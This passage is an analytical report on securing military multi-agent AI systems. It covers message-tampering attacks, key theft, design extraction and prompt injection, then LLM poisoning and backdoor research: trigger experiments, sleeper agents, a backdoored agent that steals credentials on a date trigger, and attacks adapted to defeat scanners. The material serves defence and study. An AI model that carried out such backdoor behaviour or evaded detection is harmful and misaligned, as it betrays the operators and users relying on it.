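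The adversary was a language model that read each intercepted message, judged how well its previous instruction had worked, and wrote a new one to suit the conversation. The victim agent treated the instruction as genuine, and its replies carried the adversary's influence to the other agents. He and colleagues ran this attack on small groups of GPT-4o agents that answered biology and physics questions or wrote short programs. In some runs the adversary tried to make the group refuse to work, and in others it tried to plant a specific wrong answer or an unwanted piece of code.

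The attack success rate ranged from about 41% to 99%, depending on the task, the software and the arrangement of the agents. Refusals were generally easy to cause, with rates of 64% or more. Planting code succeeded in at least 73% of attempts, perhaps because the program still did its original job, so the other agents did not object.

How the agents were connected mattered most for planted answers. With one of the two software frameworks, the attack on biology questions succeeded 93% of the time when three agents worked in a chain, but only 44% of the time when all three could talk to one another. In the chain, the last agent received messages only from the victim. In the open group, a separate model judged the answer after reading all the agents' messages, including those that disagreed. A headquarters could use this result when deciding which agents can message each other, but a 44% success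 rate is still far too high for truck orders.

Some of the planted answers were also fairly easy to spot, because the adversary had to shift the answer by four letters, such as from B to F, on questions whose options run from A to D. An adversary who changed 900 shells to 1,900 would leave a number that looks ordinary, so the lower rates may understate the danger in supply work.

The experiment began with the adversary already able to change messages, so its results don't show how hard it is to gain that ability. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) notes that exchanges between agents often lack strong authentication and protection against alteration. That similar study trained a model to plan inconspicuous changes over several rounds. When agents run inside one program, they may exchange messages as function calls, and an adversary must get into that program or its computer to change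 them. When the agents run on separate servers, an adversary can also attack the network between them. The assessor can mark which arrows on the map cross a network and protect those first.

### Stolen keys

A clone with a stolen key is harder to stop than an agent that only claims a false identity. Agents also use tokens, short pieces of data that grant access to whoever presents them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, adversaries can steal keys and tokens when an organisation never changes them, shares them between agents or stores them badly.

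Suppose the four intelligence agents in the headquarters share one key because they run on the same model. An intruder who copies the key from the movement tracker can also send messages as the threat assessor. The logs cannot show which of the four agents acted, and the staff cannot cancel the stolen key without stopping all four. If each agent had its own key, the staff could cancel only the movement tracker's key and continue without tracks for an hour.

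Monitoring software may miss a duplicate agent because it learns what the agent normally does, and a careful thief can keep the duplicate within that range for a long time. A better clue is any sign that two programs are using one key, such as the supply planner connecting from two computers at once or two different messages carrying the same serial number. A thief can avoid leaving these signs by waiting until the original is switched off, so the staff should also record when each agent is supposed to be running.

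### Extra copies

An adversary may not need to steal anything if the system readily admits new agents. The coordinator in the headquarters treats a threat as established once three intelligence agents report it. If the adversary added two imagery analysis agents, each with its own valid key, one false description could arrive three times and meet that threshold. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Better proof of identity does not stop it, because every copy can prove that it is the agent it claims to be. The system has to control who may register an agent and which agents' reports count toward the three.

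Copies can also appear without an intruder. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and the five countries' agencies warn that operators may not see these sub-agents. If each one inherits all its creator's permissions, a supply-planning agent with access to a neighbouring unit's stock records may become ten agents with that access, and someone must secure and eventually stop each one. An adversary who influences the original agent through prompt injection could use the copies to get around a limit on queries per agent.

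The headquarters can give each sub-agent its own key, a record of its creator and a short lifetime. Limits on votes and queries should apply to an agent and its sub-agents as a group, so that ten sub-agents of the imagery analyst still count as one imagery analyst.

### Building a replica for rehearsal

An adversary can also copy a system by questioning it. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents MASLeak, an attack that aims to reconstruct a multi-agent system's private design, such as its instructions, its tools and the way its agents connect. The adversary sends queries and reads the answers, without access to the code. Carefully written queries cause each agent to disclose how it is set up and pass the request to the next agent. The replies accumulate in the final output, which the adversary receives.

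The researchers tested MASLeak on synthetic systems and on applications they had set up themselves on Coze and CrewAI, two real platforms for building agents. The result is therefore evidence about how people commonly build such systems, but it does not show how well a guarded military network would resist the attack.

An adversary who had the instructions given to the report reader and the threat assessor could test false reports on a similar model without first training an imitation. The replica only has to react in roughly the same way as the real agents.

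To question the system, the adversary must also receive its answers. Someone who controls only a public channel can send text in but can't see the response, unless a drone can watch the resulting truck movements. Someone using an authorised user's stolen password, or a partner force that receives summaries, is in a much better position. Identity checks may not stop them, because the identity they present may be valid. Staff can also limit the number of queries, look for questions about the system's instructions and tools, and remove internal notes from what leaves the system.

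Some designs will leak anyway, so the headquarters' security must not depend on keeping agents' instructions secret. No key should appear in an agent's instructions or memory, because a replica built from a stolen design could then log in.

### From a key to a delegation record

An example request shows how the defences work. The officer asks for a resupply plan, and the supply planner needs a neighbouring division's stock records.

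The supply planner first needs a private key that no other agent holds and a matching public key. Ordinary software keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The private key should stay out of the language model's input, since a model can reveal any text it has received. Keeping the key in a hardware module that never releases it is safer still, because an intruder can then use the key only while they have access to that computer.

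When the supply planner connects to the stock database, the database must verify which agent is connecting, and the planner must verify that it has reached the real database. Each side therefore proves that it holds its own private key. The usual method is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the standard that protects web connections. On most websites, only the site proves that it holds its key.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents and services, citing non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. TLS alone does not provide this, because both ends share the keys that protect messages during a connection, so the receiver could have written the record itself. The sender has to sign each important message separately to provide proof that will convince an investigator.

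The database then looks up the supply planner's key in a trusted registry, which lists every approved agent with its key and role. It refuses any agent or key that is not on the list. Staff also need to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are actually running. If the registry lists seven agents and nine are connected, staff need to investigate the two extra agents. If one of the seven has been silent for a month, a thief may still be able to use its key. The registry is also a valuable target, so the agents should not have permission to change it.

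The request carries a signature that covers the sender, the recipient, the content, the time and a serial number. If anyone changes a single character, the signature no longer matches. The database rejects a request that is too old or has a serial number it has already accepted, which stops an attacker from replaying an old fuel order. If messages expire after 60 seconds and the two clocks differ by two minutes, the database will refuse genuine requests. Serial numbers avoid this problem as long as the database keeps its record of them after a restart.

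The supply planner must also show that it is allowed to see these particular records. It presents a credential, which here is a signed statement of what it may do and until when. The five countries' agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done instead of permanent passwords. They also want the system to check permission at every request. If it checks only at start-up, an agent can keep using an approval that staff have since withdrawn.

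Finally, the request needs a delegation record, because the supply planner is acting for someone else. The record could state that the officer asked for a three-day resupply plan, that the coordinator passed the task to the supply planner, and that the planner may read one division's stock records until 14:30 and may not pass this permission on. Each agent that delegates can narrow the permission but never widen it. The record is sent with the task, so the database can check the task's origin, purpose and scope.

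Without such a record, an agent with wide permissions may use them for someone who lacks them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates. A user outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because it has permission to. Hatami and colleagues describe a similar danger in A2A, where a compromised agent can delegate a task to another agent to reach tools it could not use directly. A tool that checks the whole chain can refuse the action because the original requester had no right to it.

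| Defence | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One key per agent | Confusion between agents, and one theft exposing several | A thief copies or uses the key |
| Mutual authentication | A stranger joining or reading the connection | A genuine agent sends something harmful |
| Trusted registry | Unlisted copies and lookalikes | A duplicate uses a listed agent's key, or an adversary edits the list |
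| Signature with freshness checks | Alteration and replay | The signed content is false |
| Short-lived credential | Long use of a stolen credential | A thief acts before it expires or manages to renew it |
| Delegation record | Use of a permission for another purpose | A harmful request fits the stated purpose |

Most of these methods are standard in ordinary computer networks, but there is less evidence on how well they work for agents. In the literature that Hossain and colleagues reviewed, papers on attacks outnumber papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

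### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and asked for comments. Many of the paper's questions are basic, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to grant it only the permissions it needs when nobody can predict every action it will have to take.

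Booth and colleagues name candidate standards for several of the jobs described above. SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. OAuth issues tokens that grant their holder specific permissions. SCIM can create, update and revoke identities across many systems at once, while NGAC stores detailed access rules and has built-in delegation. Most of these parts already exist, but there is no tested way to combine them for agents. NIST plans to build an example from commercial products and publish a practical guide to it.

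The proposed scope leaves gaps for a military user. It covers agents inside an organisation that controls both the agents and the systems they use, and for now it excludes external agents from untrusted sources. A coalition headquarters will often have to deal with a partner's agent, whose keys and registry it does not manage, and even a close ally may have an intruder on its network.

The draft has drawn more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for 10 November. Galluzzo is one of the draft's four authors.

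### Six hours without contact

Short-lived credentials work best on a reliable network. Suppose a forward unit's agents use credentials that last 15 minutes and come from a server at division headquarters. A thief who copies one can use it for at most 15 minutes. But if the unit loses contact for six hours, its own agents also stop working within 15 minutes and stay locked out until contact returns. An adversary who can jam the link could therefore shut down the unit's planning without breaking any cryptographic keys.

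A 12-hour credential can outlast an interruption in contact, but anyone who steals it can use it for up to 12 hours. It may also expire before contact returns. If the agent renews its credential only when the old one expires, and contact fails at a random moment, there is an even chance that the credential has less than six hours left.

The unit can improve on both by renewing credentials early. To survive an interruption, a credential must last at least as long as the interruption plus the time between renewals. If a credential is valid for six hours and 15 minutes and is renewed every 15 minutes, it always has at least six hours left when contact fails. This cuts the longest time a thief can use a stolen credential from 12 hours to six and a quarter, and the credential still outlasts the interruption if the unit's estimate of six hours is right.

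Another option is to put a small credential server inside the unit. It keeps issuing 15-minute credentials during the interruption, so a stolen one soon expires. However, the server becomes a valuable target, because an intruder who controls it can create as many credentials as it is allowed to issue. Headquarters can limit the damage by allowing the server to issue credentials only to that unit's agents, and only for a fixed period after the last contact.

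| Arrangement | During a six-hour interruption | Longest use of one stolen credential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, renewed by headquarters | Agents stop within 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 hours, renewed at expiry | Agents may or may not last | 12 hours |
| 6 hours 15 minutes, renewed every 15 minutes | Agents continue | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes, renewed by a server in the unit | Agents continue | 15 minutes, unless the thief controls the server |

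The last column assumes that the thief cannot renew the credential and that nobody cancels it. While the link works, headquarters can cancel a stolen credential as soon as someone notices the theft. During the interruption, the cancellation cannot reach the unit, and a duplicate agent there could keep operating until the credential expires.

The agents need permission to read the unit's own stock records for six hours, but they don't need permission to send truck requests to division while the link is down, because no request can get through. They could therefore hold a long-lived credential for local reading and a 15-minute one for anything that leaves the unit. A thief with the long-lived credential would still learn how much ammunition the unit has, but could not order trucks in the unit's name when contact returns.

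The five countries' agencies do not address this problem. They recommend that a central service check identity and permission for each request, but a unit that has lost communications cannot reach one. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out planning supply for a unit in combat. A commander who adopts their controls in the field will have to decide how much access to allow agents without the central check, and for how long.

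### A genuine agent with a false statement

Suppose the headquarters has all these defences in place when the false post about enemy armour arrives. The report reader again marks the sighting as confirmed, and its software adds the time, a new serial number and a valid signature. The threat assessor checks all three correctly and accepts a false statement from a genuine agent.

The signature proves that the report reader sent these words and that nobody changed them on the way, but it does not show whether the sighting of armour was real. An adversary who can influence what an agent reads, what it remembers or how its model behaves does not need to steal its key, because the agent will sign the adversary's message itself. An investigator can still use the signature to trace the word "confirmed" to the report reader, but then has to examine both the post and the model, which turned an unverified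 sighting into a confirmed one.

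## Checking models and training data for poisoning

The report reader may have called the sighting confirmed only because of the false post. But someone may also have trained its model, which all four intelligence agents share, to do so.

### How corrupted examples reach a model

A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are usually billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, so an adversary who can add examples can change the model's behaviour without breaking into the computer that runs it.

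Much of the exposure to poisoning comes in pretraining, when a developer trains a new model on vast amounts of mostly public text. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, describes datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them controls what later developers download from them. For one dataset, enough domains to do damage cost as little as $60.

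Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples of a particular job, such as patrol reports paired with good summaries. Outside contractors often supply these examples, and an adversary might have someone on a contractor's staff. The headquarters may also receive a finished model that somebody has already corrupted, which will still malfunction even if the headquarters' own data is clean.

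Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. ExecutiveGov cites research in which poisoning 3% of the training data reduced accuracy by 11%, a drop that ordinary tests could reveal. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally until the trigger appears. A threat-assessment model with a backdoor might assess reports accurately for a year, then classify every sighting near a particular bridge as harmless.

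The NSA guidance suggests that gradual changes in performance usually mean drift, as real-world conditions diverge from the training data, while abrupt changes may indicate an attack. This distinction is sensible for diagnosing a model whose performance has degraded, but it doesn't help detect a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, because such a backdoor causes neither kind of change.

### The 250-document study

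*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an adversary had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

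They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test this, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents,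 models of all four sizes ended training with increases above 200, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If poisoning required a fixed share of the training text, the larger model would have needed about 22 times as many documents.

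Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack required. This casts some doubt on the NSA guidance, which recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison. Clean data may work better after the model has been trained on the poison. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

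The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic states that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Press reports have overstated the result. ExecutiveGov wrote that 250 documents could put a backdoor into "an LLM of any size", and TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* made much the same claim. The researchers are partly to blame, because Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's authors, announced the result under the same title with the words "regardless of model size".

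ExecutiveGov also wrote that an adversary need only "post" the documents online, but in the study the documents were already in the training data. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent.

### What the 2026 experiments added

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that a certain text called for a certain command.

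The largest agent wrote the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text (a file path containing a company's name), and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Post-training hardly helped, since the rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% later. Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

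These attacks used a large amount of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues equate 0.0005% of their training data with 2,500 documents, so 0.1% would be about half a million. With only 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not test the ordinary-text trigger with so few documents, and it might well have worked better.

An adversary must also get the poisoned documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments planted on public web pages would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so getting 250 poisoned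 pages into the training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, or far fewer if the adversary skipped pages without comments. But 250 comments might not have the same effect as the documents in the 250-document study, because the comments averaged only 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Post-training removed most of this preference, and removed more of it in the larger models.

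| Experiment | Largest model | Poison | Planted behaviour | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.1% of tokens | A command after ordinary text | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 2,500 documents | A command after a rare string | 1.4% of prompts, one run |
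| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 0.1% of tokens | Preference for a company | 2.6 points left of 19.0 |

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with attacks growing stronger as models got larger. The two experiments may be compatible. A general preference can show up in any answer, so ordinary training can dilute it. Clean training examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does not correct the backdoor. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, post-training offers the headquarters some protection against a general preference and much less against a backdoor.

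### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

Concern that hidden behaviour can survive later training goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to behave helpfully when told it was one year and harmfully when told it was a later one. According to *SilentCall* (2026), the harmful behaviour persisted through safety training. The models would have passed a safety test that never mentioned the later year. Souly and colleagues add that the behaviour was more likely to persist in larger models, but that Hubinger's team had not planted the backdoors during pretraining.

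Detection has since improved. Before a model writes anything, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how a simple classifier trained on activations could recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the classifier's training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A defender who can detect a backdoor this way may still be unable to switch it off. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's behaviour.

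Other methods look for the trigger itself. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, isolates suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

An adversary who knows how a scanner works can design around it, and a state intelligence service would presumably read the published research on scanners. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

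A search for a backdoor's trigger can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the search found phrases about deployment for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but an analyst would have known where to look. How closely a phrase must match the trigger seems to vary. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoor, whereas a similar-looking trigger rarely did so in the models fine-tuned by Souly and colleagues.

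Removing a backdoor is less certain than detecting one. Researchers have tried deleting the parts of a model that seem to carry the backdoor and training the model further on clean data, but Hu and colleagues found that clean training can leave a backdoor almost untouched. If the headquarters finds a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. natoaktual.cz, summarising a Military.com article, reports that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is looking for ways to detect backdoor behaviour before deployment.

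### Small datasets and a shared model

Military fine-tuning often has to use small, specialised datasets. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the headquarters' model on 4,000 old patrol reports, each with a summary. Someone on the contractor's staff adds 50 reports that mention a northern bridge, each with a summary that describes the sighting as confirmed. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, more clean reports would not have given much protection.

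Fifty poisoned training examples may be more than enough to plant a backdoor in a model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested between 3 and 50 on adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model with little computation. The 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and still scored at least 96.6% on clean inputs. A contractor who chose a more capable model would therefore not necessarily get a safer one.

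But people can also read a small dataset. If a reviewer picks 200 of the 4,000 reports at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 poisoned reports is among them. A single wrongly confirmed sighting looks like a clerk's mistake, though, and the pattern only becomes clear when the reviewer sees several together. Reading all 4,000 reports at two minutes each would take about 130 hours, which is reasonable for a model that will influence where troops go.

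The bridge's name makes a good trigger for the same reason file paths did. The adversary does not have to plant anything on the day of the attack, because genuine patrol reports will mention the bridge. The name will pass from those reports into summaries, tracks and image descriptions, where it can set off the same backdoor in all four intelligence agents. The coordinator's rule that three agents must agree does not protect against this. The NSA guidance recommends combining several distinct models, which would help as long as they did not come from the same poisoned source.

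### Poisoning an adversary's model

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army judge advocate, argues that the United States should covertly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. Corrupted training images might make their drones more likely to misidentify American vehicles. Conti expects that the operation would be cheap and that finding the corrupted data would be expensive. Even a suspicion of poisoning could help the United States if it made enemy commanders distrust their software and return to slower human methods.

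Conti proposes Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis, which covers covert action and requires a presidential finding and notification of Congress. He thinks planners should also apply the principles of the law of armed conflict, although he does not regard them as binding in peacetime. Planners would choose military systems as targets, expect a concrete advantage, and avoid civilian harm disproportionate to it. However, Title 50 is domestic law, so it determines who in Washington may approve an operation but not whether the operation is lawful internationally.

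Conti concedes that the adversary might detect the poison, or might keep using the damaged system anyway and blame the United States if it killed civilians. Conti also concedes that retaliation is plausible, since American forces themselves rely on open, commercial and foreign data.

The civilian risk looks harder to manage than Conti suggests. He proposes triggers that work only in well-defined military situations, but the experiments with alternative trigger words show that a backdoor can respond to more inputs than its designer intended. A drone that no longer recognises a tank may also mistake something else for one. Poison placed in public data could end up in models used by allies, hospitals or the Pentagon. Having an insider plant it at the adversary's laboratory would avoid much of that spread, and Conti considers this the most effective route and the riskiest.

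### What each check can establish

The headquarters should start with the datasets, since everything later depends on them. The NSA guidance recommends keeping a signed record of where each item came from and who changed it, which people can add to but not delete from. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if any part of a file changes. If a dataset fails this check just before training, the developer should stop and audit it. Together these measures can show that the 4,000 reports used in training are the ones an officer approved, but not that the officer read them carefully. For pages scraped from the web, there may be no approved original to compare with.

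Supplier records cover the part of a model's history that the headquarters did not see. They should name the original model, every dataset used since, and each company that trained it further. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announces joint guidance for defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others. The guidance advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a model is free from "known compromised data". A supplier that never checked for poisoning could truthfully sign such a certificate, so evidence of how the supplier filtered the data, with test results, is more useful.

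Comparing a model with a clean version can reveal changes in its behaviour. The tester gives the same 1,000 reports to the contractor's model and to the version that existed before fine-tuning, then examines every disagreement. Most will reflect improvements that the headquarters wanted, but if many of the rest involve one bridge, the pattern is worth investigating. The comparison covers only the reports tested, and if the earlier version was already poisoned, both models may give the same wrong answer.

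Trigger search tests a model on phrases beyond those in the reports testers already have, but trying every possible phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion two-word phrases, which would take 29 days to test at 1,000 a second. Three-word phrases would take about 4,000 years. Scanners therefore use clues inside the model to narrow the search. A hit that testers can reproduce is strong evidence of a backdoor, while a clean scan only rules out the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find. Testers should also try the names, dates and grid references that matter to the unit, because a general scanner doesn't prioritise them.

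The tests then have to be repeated after every update. The NSA guidance calls for verifying a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. Fine-tuning can also trigger a backdoor, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), so a model that was safe on delivery could turn harmful when the headquarters adapts it to local reports. Other triggers consist of several short strings spread over a conversation, so a test with single prompts would miss them.

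Testers should read the log of tool calls as well as the agent's answers. In *SilentCall*, researchers fine-tuned an agent to steal credentials when the system date was in 2026. The user saw the same reply whether or not the agent stole them, so only the extra tool call revealed the theft. A test with the system date set to 2025 would not have triggered that call.

### Closed commercial models

Many of these checks are impossible for a closed model, whose weights customers cannot access. The Microsoft scanner does not work on such models, and neither do methods that read weights or activations. The customer usually cannot inspect the pretraining data either. GenAI.mil relies on commercial models, so this affects a large part of the Pentagon's everyday use of AI.

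The remaining checks mostly test the model from outside. If a tester tries 3,000 representative reports and finds no errors, the error rate on similar reports is probably below 0.1%. But this doesn't show how the model behaves when a trigger appears, because the adversary chose a trigger that would be absent from such tests. The customer can still control its own fine-tuning data, and needs to, because that data can poison even a closed model. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

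A contract can require the supplier to let cleared inspectors run scans on its premises, to disclose which datasets and contractors it used, and to keep each version of the model available until the headquarters has tested the next one. Without the last condition, the supplier could replace the model overnight, and the headquarters would be relying on test results for a model it no longer uses.

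## Protecting reports, documents and shared memory

The headquarters could obtain a clean model from an honest supplier and still send its trucks to the wrong bridge, because even a sound model will usually reach a false conclusion from false information. An adversary can get false information into a running system by broadcasting false signals to its sensors, planting false stories in public sources, hiding instructions in a document, or getting a false entry into shared memory. False signals and planted stories mislead the agents about the world, while a hidden instruction changes what an agent tries to do. A false memory entry can do either, and can keep doing so long after the original report is gone.

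### False position signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that signals from several satellites take to arrive. The signals arrive so weak that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Attackers often combine the two. Ramsey Faragher, who runs the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming first makes the receiver lose the real satellites. The receiver then searches for similar signals and locks on to the louder imitation. Unlike impersonating an agent, attacking a receiver this way requires no access to the military network.

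In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia was crossing the Red Sea when its displays showed it jumping hundreds of miles south and heading in a new direction. The crew became disoriented and the ship ran aground. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the accident caused millions of dollars of damage, and the salvage took more than five weeks. Faragher attributes two groundings and a collision that year to interference with satellite navigation and puts their total cost at close to $100 million.

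Ships also broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so one ship's false position can appear on everybody's map. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reported that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran. The count comes from Windward, a shipping intelligence firm. Some of the ships appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant or on Iranian land. Armed forces use this interference mainly against drones and missiles, so the ships were bystanders. The problem extends beyond this war, and RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) covers the Georgia Tech research that identified the 22 areas.

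These incidents misled human crews, but a movement tracker using the same feed would start from the same false positions. Simple checks can catch crude falsifications, such as a convoy that appears to cover 30 km in ten minutes, a speed of 180 km/h. A patient adversary could instead shift the reported position by 500 metres every ten minutes, which adds only 3 km/h to the apparent speed. After five hours, the supply planner would be sending fuel to a place 15 km from the trucks.

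### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a collection of websites and social media accounts that republish pro-Russian propaganda. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Few people seem to read them. The network's suspected purpose is to fill the web with propaganda so that chatbots will repeat it, which researchers called "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

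A chatbot may learn this material in training or find it through a web search while answering a question. Web search is the more urgent problem for the headquarters, because a story can reach the report reader within hours of publication.

Leaked documents show that at least one other Russian organisation has planned something similar. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Social Design Agency, a Kremlin-linked body under Western sanctions, planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Such plans are not evidence that the method works, but some Pravda material does reach chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found it in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, which did not disclose the network's links to Russia.

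Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten chatbots did so 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots eight times each in April 2025, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the claim. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the NewsGuard audit for withholding its full set of prompts, and for treating answers that flagged a claim as disinformation the same as answers that repeated it.

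Later tests also turned up few Pravda links. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found two in 300 answers, although 18% of the answers cited a source tied to the Russian state. The German broadcaster NDR got a Pravda citation in response to two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the links they found to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 came from the ten narrow prompts, where they made up about 11% of the answers, and none from the three broad ones. The researchers conclude that ordinary users will rarely meet such material, which seems fair. But intelligence staff ask narrow questions about obscure places every day, and in wartime there may be no reliable reporting from a contested village.

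In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested questions of this kind by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets don't cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of the answers repeated the claim. That figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all 128. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 34%.

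One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. The threat assessor would need that caveat, but a one-line summary could easily omit it.

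GDI also blocked 191 known sites for Claude. In 34 matched answers, the blocked sites' appearances fell from 30 to one. Yet the block did not measurably change how many answers agreed with the claim (10 in one condition, 13 in the other), perhaps because other sites carried the same story. Adversaries can also choose respectable-looking sites. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models, and about one in six supported claims by a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions.

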